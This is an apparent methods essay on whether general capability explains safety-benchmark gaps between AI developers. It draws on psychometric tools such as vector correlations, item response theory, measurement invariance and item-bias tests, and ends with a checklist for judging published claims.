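The vector correlation is 0.95, or 0.90 with raw gaps, even though the filter produced A's whole lead. The items are equally good measures of readiness to refuse, so their true loadings don't vary. The correlation is high because the filter prevents more failures on items where failures are more common, and those items also have the highest item-total correlations. An analyst who mistook the item-total correlations for general-factor loadings would wrongly conclude that A's lead follows the general factor.

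A ceiling that affects only one group can have the opposite effect. If frontier models pass an item every time and small models pass it half the time, the gap is large, but the item-total correlation among the frontier models is zero or undefined. Item B in Wicherts's table nearly fits this description. Whether ceilings raise or lower the vector correlation therefore depends partly on which group's loadings the analyst uses.

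### Whole benchmarks at a ceiling or floor

Averaging items into one benchmark score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score near the highest level yet reached and their scores can't be reliably told apart. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. Krakauer notes that a benchmark is useless for factor analysis once its scores no longer vary between models.

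As a benchmark saturates, the variance in models' scores becomes mostly noise before it disappears. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, the models average 70%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The random error from the choice of items has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the reliability is 0.83. If newer models average 98% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the random error is still about 1.4 points and the reliability falls to 0.34.

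Differences in reliability between benchmarks can reverse a vector correlation. Suppose three benchmarks of the first kind and three saturated benchmarks each have true loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and true gaps of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The true vector correlation is −1, but the observed one is +0.55, because low reliability shrinks both the loadings and the gaps of the saturated benchmarks. Jensen's correction for reliability would restore the −1 if the analyst knew the reliabilities, but at a score of 98% these depend on about two failed items per model.

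A floor causes the same problem on benchmarks where a low score means safe. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), several of 21 models almost never complied with harmful requests, while refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03. The two behaviours may well be unrelated, but a relation is hard to detect when scores on one measure are bunched near zero.

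### What item response theory repairs

Item response theory describes an item by its relation to ability instead of its pass rate in a sample. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used for safety benchmarks, the equation is:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that point. If the equation holds in both groups, both numbers are the same in each, apart from sampling error and the choice of scale. Item B in Wicherts's table has a difficulty of 0 in both the low and high groups, although its item-total correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.04. In the constructed example, an analysis of B's models would show six items of equal discrimination, so there would be no spurious loadings to correlate with the gaps.

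The term p × (1 − p) still affects how much information an item gives about a model's ability. That information equals the item's discrimination squared times p × (1 − p), so an item with a 99% chance of being passed gives about a twenty-fifth as much as an equally discriminating item with a 50% chance. The term now makes the loadings uncertain instead of biasing them, which is an improvement because an analyst can see the uncertainty in the error margins.

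If every model passes an item, its difficulty can't be estimated, because any sufficiently low value fits the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting. They also had to restrain extreme estimates. Without that step, the 25 AdvBench items that seemed most discriminating in one half of the models kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half, compared with 68% when the step was included. Larger samples don't always help. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Naglieri Nonverbal Ability Test (NNAT-I)*, a study of 1,130 Turkish pupils, left out the first nine items because nearly everyone passed them.

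### An ability that need not be general capability

Item response theory can't identify the ability it estimates. Wicherts makes this objection even about Raven's, which many psychologists regard as a good measure of g. Performance may also depend on spatial ability or working memory, and scores have risen especially fast over the generations, a rise that many researchers don't attribute to g. Showing that a gap on Raven's is a gap in g would require other kinds of test.

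The objection is stronger for safety benchmarks, where the estimated ability may be little more than a readiness to refuse, and may not be a single trait. Stewart and colleagues predicted held-out HarmBench results with one ability per model, then with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. The prediction error (log-loss) fell from 0.322 for the best single-ability version to 0.258. The researchers suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on what a model has memorised, but separating the other two kinds still improved prediction slightly when they removed those items.

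To include general capability in the analysis, an evaluator needs a capability score from other benchmarks. Correlating each item with that score would bring back the artefact, because an item that 99% of models pass can't correlate above 0.27 with any normally distributed score. A logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of passing change with capability, avoids that limit. But if only one of 81 models fails the item, the estimate depends almost entirely on how capable that model is.

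## Tests that separate capability from other sources of a gap

An analyst can compare two groups of models at equal capability on each benchmark separately, without computing correlations across benchmarks. This shows how much of the gap is associated with differences in capability scores. Factor models also account for error in those scores. Item-level tests show which questions produce the gap, and experiments that hold the model fixed come closest to showing what causes it.

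### Comparing groups at equal capability

The analyst estimates how steeply a safety score rises with capability among models of the same group, using one common slope for both groups. The adjusted gap is then:

adjusted gap = raw gap − slope × capability gap

In the panel of eighteen models, OpenAI's six lead the other twelve by 14.5 points on GPQA. The adjustment gives these results, in raw score units:

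| Safety score | Raw gap | Slope per 10 GPQA points | Part predicted by GPQA | Adjusted gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | +0.19 | 0.08 | +0.12 | +0.07 | −0.24 to 0.37 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.06 | 0.04 | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.10 |
| InjecAgent robustness | +0.26 | 0.03 | +0.04 | +0.22 | −0.02 to 0.47 |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.07 | 0.05 | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.11 |

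The vector correlation of 0.63 for these models does not show how much the role of capability varies across the four measures. Differences in GPQA score account for all of OpenAI's lead in balanced accuracy, about two thirds of its lead in specificity and 15% of its lead on InjecAgent. On AgentHarm, OpenAI's models are behind, and adjusting for GPQA doubles the deficit because more capable models tend to score slightly higher there. The intervals for all four adjusted gaps include zero, so the panel is too small to establish any of them.

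The assumption of a common slope looks doubtful for AgentHarm. Scoring ten points higher on GPQA is associated with a safety score 0.12 higher among OpenAI's models, but only 0.01 higher among other developers' models. With separate slopes, the adjusted gap depends on the GPQA score used for the comparison. It is −0.24 at a score of 44, the other developers' average, and −0.09 at 59, OpenAI's average.

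Error in the capability measure causes a more predictable bias. Suppose a safety score depends only on capability, so that the raw gap is the true slope times the capability gap. Let R be the share of the exam's variance within groups that reflects general capability. Random error doesn't change the average gap on the exam, but it flattens the estimated slope to R times its true value. The adjustment then removes too little:

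adjusted gap = (1 − R) × raw gap

If R is 0.8, a fifth of the gap remains, and the more capable group wrongly appears safer at equal capability. The adjusted gap in specificity in the table would vanish if R were 0.65. The InjecAgent gap would vanish only if R were 0.15, so a poor capability measure is unlikely to explain it. Correcting for error in the capability measure would increase OpenAI's deficit on AgentHarm.

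Analysts often underestimate this error because they consider only the choice of questions. That choice added little error when Wang and colleagues ran GPQA themselves, since its split-half reliability was 0.97. But a model can be better at science than at other things, and the developers who reported the scores in the table may have tested under different conditions. Repeating the adjustment with several capability benchmarks is a simple check.

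Even with a perfect capability score, the adjustment wouldn't isolate the causal effect of capability. If a company's more capable models also get more safety training, the slope includes the effect of that training as well as the effect of capability. The fourth column can therefore show at most that capability predicts the gap.

Analysts can avoid using the slope by comparing models with nearly equal capability. Among models at about 0.8 on Wang and colleagues' capability scale, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Their safety scores differed widely despite their similar capability, though three models prove little about their developers.

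Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, provide a similar comparison in Korean. Their benchmark has 4,500 jailbreak prompts about locally specific harms, such as a fraud built on South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits, spread over ten countries and languages. They measured general ability with Global-MMLU, a multilingual academic exam:

| Model, tested in Korean | Global-MMLU | Attacks that succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent replies |
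|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.6% | 45.3% | |
| A.X-K1 | 82.4% | 90.0% | 2.7% |
| SOLAR-100B | 82.0% | 32.0% | 33.1% |

A.X-K1 is about twice as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.4, although their exam scores differ by less than the margin of error. SOLAR-100B has the lowest attack success rate, but a third of its replies neither helped the attacker nor refused. In French, the small model CroissantLLM scored 21.6% on the exam, where guessing would give 25%. Only 8.0% of attacks on it succeeded, and 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. An analyst should separate such replies from refusals before adjusting for capability, because the adjustment doesn't distinguish them.

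### Fitting one factor model to two groups

A multi-group factor model estimates capability from several benchmarks, which corrects for most of the error in a single exam. For each group and benchmark, a line relates the expected score to the capability factor. The line has an intercept and a slope, called the loading, and the residual variance measures the scatter of scores around it. The analyst fits the model to both groups together, constrains these quantities to be equal across the groups one set at a time, and checks how much the fit gets worse.

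*Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (Wicherts and Dolan, 2010) explains why all three sets matter. If the loadings differ, the lines have different slopes, and the gap between equally capable models depends on how capable they are. Suppose company A runs a filter that catches nearly all malicious instructions planted in data, while company B relies on its models to notice them. A's models will score high whatever their capability, while B's will score higher the more capable they are. A's lead will be large among weak models and small among strong ones, so no single figure can describe it.

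If only the intercepts differ, the lines are parallel and one group scores higher at every level of capability. In the one-factor model, capability does not explain this difference, which could come from refusal training or a biased grader.

Unequal residual variances mean that the scores of equally capable models vary more in one group than in the other. This doesn't change the average gap, but it matters to anyone asking about a company's least safe model. The variances can also differ because some models are measured less precisely than others. On InjecAgent, the random error is about 0.02 for o3-mini, which gave usable output on every item, and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, which often didn't. Strict factorial invariance requires all three sets to be equal, while strong factorial invariance allows the residual variances to differ.

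Psychologists usually treat an intercept difference as bias because they want the test to measure a broad ability. Wicherts and Dolan point out that whether it is bias depends on the test's purpose. Dutch and Spanish studies found that men scored higher on a general-knowledge test than women with the same verbal ability. This is bias if the test is meant to measure verbal ability, but it may be a real difference in general knowledge. Safety evaluators usually want to measure something specific, such as whether a model resists attacks, so an intercept difference may be the part of a safety gap that they most want to find. It can also be a scoring fault, and evaluators can't tell which it is from the factor model.

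### Why equal loadings are not enough

Many researchers compare only the loadings, as Jensen's congruence check does. Wicherts reviewed 110 studies from 2005 that used multi-group factor models to test invariance and found that only 27 tested the intercepts. Of the 69 studies whose abstracts reported invariance, only 16 could rule out intercept differences.

A Dutch intelligence test for children, the RAKIT, shows what this omission can hide. In 2004, te Nijenhuis and colleagues compared children of immigrants with other Dutch children. They found equal loadings, little bias in single items and only slight differences in how well the test predicted school grades, and concluded that it was highly valid for immigrant children. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the data with the intercepts included and concluded that the bias was "quite severe". Unfamiliar Dutch words could cause such bias if they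 lowered every immigrant child's score on a verbal subtest without changing how strongly the subtest follows general ability.

Experiments can test whether the method detects a cause that researchers introduced. *Stereotype threat and group differences in test performance* (2005) applies it to three experiments on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. The experimenters varied the threat that minorities and women faced, and its effect showed up in the factor models as measurement bias. AI researchers could run a cleaner version by putting a refusal filter on a randomly chosen half of a set of models and checking whether the resulting difference appears in the intercepts rather than in capability.

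### The strong and weak forms as rival models

Dolan and colleagues turn the two forms of Spearman's hypothesis into models that an analyst can fit to the same data and compare. Both models require invariance. The strong model lets the groups differ only on g, and the weak model also lets them differ separately on at least one narrower ability.

For example, suppose that language, reasoning and coding have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a general factor, and that group A leads by 0.72, 0.64 and 0.86. These gaps contradict the strong form, because coding has the lowest loading and the largest gap. A weak form fits them exactly:

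| | Language | Reasoning | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part from a general lead of 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Separate lead | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total gap | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

In this account, the general factor produces 86% of the average gap. But a general lead of 0.4 with separate leads of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.58 would give the same three totals, and the general factor would then produce only 43%. Three separate leads and no general lead would fit just as well. To estimate the general factor's share, the analyst has to assume that at least one narrower ability has no separate lead. Fit indices that reward simplicity favour the account in the table, which uses only two numbers, but that advantage can be small when the data contain sampling error.

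This happened when Dolan (2000), in *Investigating Spearman's hypothesis by means of multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*, and Dolan and Hamaker (2001) reanalysed US results from two children's intelligence tests, the WISC-R and the K-ABC. Invariance held in both, so the tests seemed to measure the same abilities in Black and white children. But models with and without g fitted about equally well, so g's share of the gaps remained unclear.

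A later paper, *Spearman’s Hypothesis in the Vietnam Experience Study and National Longitudinal Survey*, reports clearer support for the hypothesis, using data on Black and white Americans from a study of Vietnam-era veterans and a large youth survey. It criticizes the method of correlated vectors for lacking sensitivity and specificity and uses multi-group factor models instead. Strict invariance was tenable in both samples, and in the models, g accounted for 87% of the group differences among the veterans and 78% in the youth survey.

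These results are much better evidence for the hypothesis than a vector correlation, because the method could have rejected invariance and didn't. The percentages are less certain than the finding of invariance, since they depend on how the chosen model divides the gaps. Neither result shows what caused the difference in g.

An AI evaluator also has to divide up a gap, but can use capability benchmarks to help. If every intercept can differ, four benchmarks give four gaps but leave five unknowns: the general lead and four intercept differences. The evaluator can assume that the intercepts are equal on several capability benchmarks, use those to estimate the general lead, and then estimate the intercept difference on each safety benchmark. This assumption fails if one company has trained its models on leaked questions from the capability benchmarks. Its capability lead would then look too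 large, and the analysis would attribute too much of its safety lead to capability.

### Testing items at equal ability

An item is fair between two groups if equally able test-takers pass it equally often. In item response theory, this means its difficulty and discrimination are the same in both groups. If its difficulty differs, the item favours one group at every level of ability, as with unequal intercepts. If its discrimination differs, the advantage depends on ability, as with unequal loadings. Psychologists call either pattern differential item functioning.

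The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for it by sorting test-takers into bands of similar ability and comparing the groups within each band. In this invented example, each company has 35 models, but A's are mostly in the high band and B's mostly in the low one:

| Ability band | B, both items | A, fair item | A, biased item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
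| High | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 37% | 63% | 77% |

On the fair item, A leads by 26 percentage points overall, but the companies have equal pass rates within every band, so ability accounts for the whole gap. On the biased item, A does better within every band. The method combines the bands into a single odds ratio of 2.4, which means the odds of passing are 2.4 times as high for a model from A as for an equally able model from B. With 70 models, however, even a difference this large isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). If a benchmark had 400 items, all of them fair, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 20 as biased, so the analyst has to correct for the number of tests.

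The choice of ability measure matters more than the choice of statistical method. Most psychologists measure ability by the total score on the same test, so their results show whether an item favours a group more than the other items do. If one company's filter raises the pass rate on every item, its models' total scores rise too, and all the items may look fair. This limitation could explain why the item tests on the RAKIT found little bias while the comparison of intercepts found a great deal. To test whether capability explains a safety gap, evaluators should match models on a separate capability score.

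In the veterans and youth survey data, a few items worked differently for Black and white test-takers. Removing them changed the gaps little more than shortening the tests would, and the overall effect on scores was negligible. In the same analysis, measures from item response theory, which avoid the influence of pass rates, gave correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 between loadings and group differences. Using these measures removes one source of spurious correlation but not the others, so the tests of bias are more informative.

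AI benchmarks can show much larger differences between sets of items. On Choi and colleagues' American prompts, attacks succeeded against Grok-4.20 3.1% of the time and against Claude-4.6-Opus 4.0% of the time. On the Spanish prompts, the rates were 48.2% and 4.2%. An evaluator who matched the two models on the American prompts would have found a 44-point difference on the Spanish ones. The language and the subject matter changed together, so either could be responsible.

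### Comparing a model with itself

Every comparison so far has been between models that differ in training data, size, developer and age. Comparing one model with itself under two conditions removes most of these differences.

Choi and colleagues did this with language, testing ten models in ten languages to get 100 pairs of exam and safety scores. They measured how often jailbreaks succeeded, and also cultural sensitivity, the share of relevant replies that accounted for a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request. In France, for example, chrysanthemums signify death, so a good reply would advise against giving them as a thank-you present. Across the 100 pairs, Global-MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with jailbreak success and at +0.84 with cultural sensitivity, so higher ability went with better scores on both.

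They then removed each model's average and each language's average. Suppose model P scores 90 in English and 80 in Korean, and model Q scores 80 and 74. P is better in both languages, and both models are better in English. Removing the averages leaves +1 for P in English, −1 for P in Korean, −1 for Q in English and +1 for Q in Korean. These figures show only how much better or worse each model does in a language than its overall level and the language would predict.

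In the real data, this step reduced the correlations to −0.03 for attack success and +0.23 for cultural sensitivity. Models were no harder to jailbreak in the languages where they were unusually capable. This is evidence against a strong causal effect of language ability on resistance to jailbreaks, and suggests that much of the original correlation came from differences between models or between languages.

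The test gives weaker evidence about general capability. As the small example shows, removing the averages leaves very little variation in exam scores. Each real score had a margin of error of about three points, so random error could have hidden a moderate relation. Also, a model that is poor at Korean keeps most of its other abilities, so the test can't show what would happen if all of them improved.

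In another comparison, Choi and colleagues changed only the language of the request. For seven countries, they gave the models the cultural scenarios in English and in the local language, and average sensitivity was almost identical, at 47.5% in both. Models did slightly better in the local language for the three European countries and slightly better in English for the other four.

They also compared direct questions about a taboo with requests that mentioned it in passing. On average, models recognised the taboo in 83.2% of the direct questions but only 49.9% of the passing mentions. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 did about equally well on the direct questions (84.9% and 83.9%), but GPT-5.4 noticed 64.4% of the passing mentions and Grok only 25.4%. Knowledge of the taboos therefore can't explain the gap between these two models. The requests with passing mentions were also longer, so the gap may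 partly reflect how well each model handles a long request.

### Fine-tuning one model

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a narrower set of examples, comes closer to an experiment that raises only capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data, including four tasks with checkable answers. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 1,840 unsafe prompts and used another model, Llama Guard, to classify the replies as harmful or not.

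They also tested SafeLoRA, which is designed to preserve a model's safety training. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after its original alignment training as the direction of safe behaviour. When a fine-tuning change departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA replaces the change with the part that agrees with it. The table gives five of the sixteen combinations of model and task. Each figure for LoRA and SafeLoRA comes from the most accurate version:

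| Model and task | Accuracy: original, LoRA, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies: original, LoRA, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 45.9%, 68.5%, 67.8% | 5.1%, 6.9%, 3.2% |
| Llama-8B, science with reasoning | 48.1%, 74.1%, 69.9% | 5.1%, 3.6%, 6.7% |
| Llama-1B, yes-or-no reading questions | 42.1%, 87.3%, 86.6% | 9.4%, 17.1%, 17.1% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 57.7%, 72.8%, 79.1% | 27.0%, 8.5%, 6.9% |
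| Qwen-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2%, 86.9%, 85.9% | 27.0%, 48.7%, 5.8% |

With LoRA, accuracy on the task rose in all sixteen combinations, but the share of harmful replies rose in eleven and fell in five. On the two tasks that required worked answers, the share of harmful replies rose in four combinations and fell in four. Getting better at a task therefore had no consistent effect on safety. This doesn't rule out an effect of general capability, since a model can improve at school mathematics without improving at anything else.

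In the first row, safety changed while capability stayed almost the same. SafeLoRA more than halved the share of harmful replies and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the effect wasn't reliable, since the most accurate SafeLoRA versions gave fewer harmful replies than LoRA in eleven combinations and more in five. The two versions in each row may also come from different training settings, so the safety step isn't always the only difference between them.

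The last row mostly reflects a measurement failure. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered unsafe prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as harmful. Fine-tuning had changed the relation between the safety score and the behaviour it was meant to measure, so measurement invariance can fail even when a model is compared with itself before and after fine-tuning.

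Changing the benchmark or judge could also reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails, another safety benchmark. For Llama-1B, the share of harmful replies tended to fall with more training, while the share of replies that complied with the request rose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety, which would have revealed the single-letter answers.

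A more direct experiment would train two copies of the same base model on the same data, except that only one copy gets the safety examples, and then measure the capability and safety of both. Comparing a developer's base model with its released chat model isn't a substitute, because the chat model has also been trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which can change both kinds of score.

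### Tens of models from a few families

Even the smallest group in the Dutch railway data had 126 people, while comparisons of AI developers have far fewer models. With six models in one group, twelve in the other, and OpenAI's lead on GPQA, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting an adjusted gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. With thirty models in each group, the analyst would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9. Testing whether loadings, intercepts and residual variances are equal across groups on several benchmarks needs far more data than estimating one adjusted gap.

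The number of models also overstates the evidence, because related models tend to have similar scores. Versions of one model may share training data, safety methods and even weights. If families have m models each and the scores within a family have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is roughly:

number of models / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Forty models in ten families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, are worth about sixteen independent models.

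It isn't always obvious which family a model belongs to. Two of the Indonesian models that Choi and colleagues tested come from the same project, but one is built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3. An analyst could group them with each other or with the models they are built on, and should check whether the choice changes the result.

Resampling by family gives a more accurate interval. The analyst randomly draws as many families as the original sample contains, with replacement, keeps all the models in each family drawn, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Desai and colleagues used this method for their 53 models from 31 families. Resampling single models instead would usually make the interval too narrow, because most samples would still include some members of every large family.

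This method doesn't work for comparing two companies, because each group then contains only one developer. Resampling OpenAI's models can show how much the company's average depends on which models were tested, but not how much another company with similar capability would differ. So the conclusion can only be about those two companies' models, not the kinds of company they represent.

When one group contains several developers, leaving out each in turn is a simple alternative. In the OpenAI comparison, leaving out Meta's three Llama models changes the adjusted gaps considerably:

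| Safety score | Adjusted gap, all models | Adjusted gap without Meta |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| InjecAgent robustness | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.14 | −0.15 |

The Llama models have the three lowest specificity scores in the panel. Without them, OpenAI's adjusted lead on specificity becomes a small deficit and its lead on InjecAgent falls by two fifths, but its deficit on AgentHarm hardly changes. If Mistral's three models are left out instead, OpenAI's adjusted gap on AgentHarm is −0.18. The AgentHarm deficit is therefore fairly stable across these two checks, although its interval still includes zero.

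In Wang and colleagues' larger panel, the differences between developers after adjustment for capability are steadier. Leaving out one developer at a time gave effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.39 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.41 to 0.69 for resisting jailbreaks, so the finding that developers differ does not depend on any single company.

### A checklist for a published claim

A reader can test a claim that capability explains a safety gap by applying these checks in order. The first three require only the published description and summary tables, and a claim that fails one of them may not need further checking.

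1. See how the authors formed the groups. If they split the models by capability, size or release date, a high vector correlation was likely from the start.
2. Check that the capability factor comes from capability benchmarks alone, that the loadings come from within the groups, and that all safety scores run in the same direction.
3. Count the independent benchmarks, then compare each gap with its loading. Widely varying ratios count against a pure capability gap, however high the correlation is.
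4. Find the gap at equal capability on each benchmark, with its interval, and see whether it holds for a second capability measure.
5. If the authors claim that the benchmarks work the same way in both groups, check that they tested intercepts as well as loadings.
6. Look for the share of unusable replies and for results from a second judge or scoring rule.
7. Check whether the result survives resampling by family or leaving out each developer in turn.
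8. If the claim is that capability causes the safety gap, look for an experiment that changed one model's capability and left its safety training alone.
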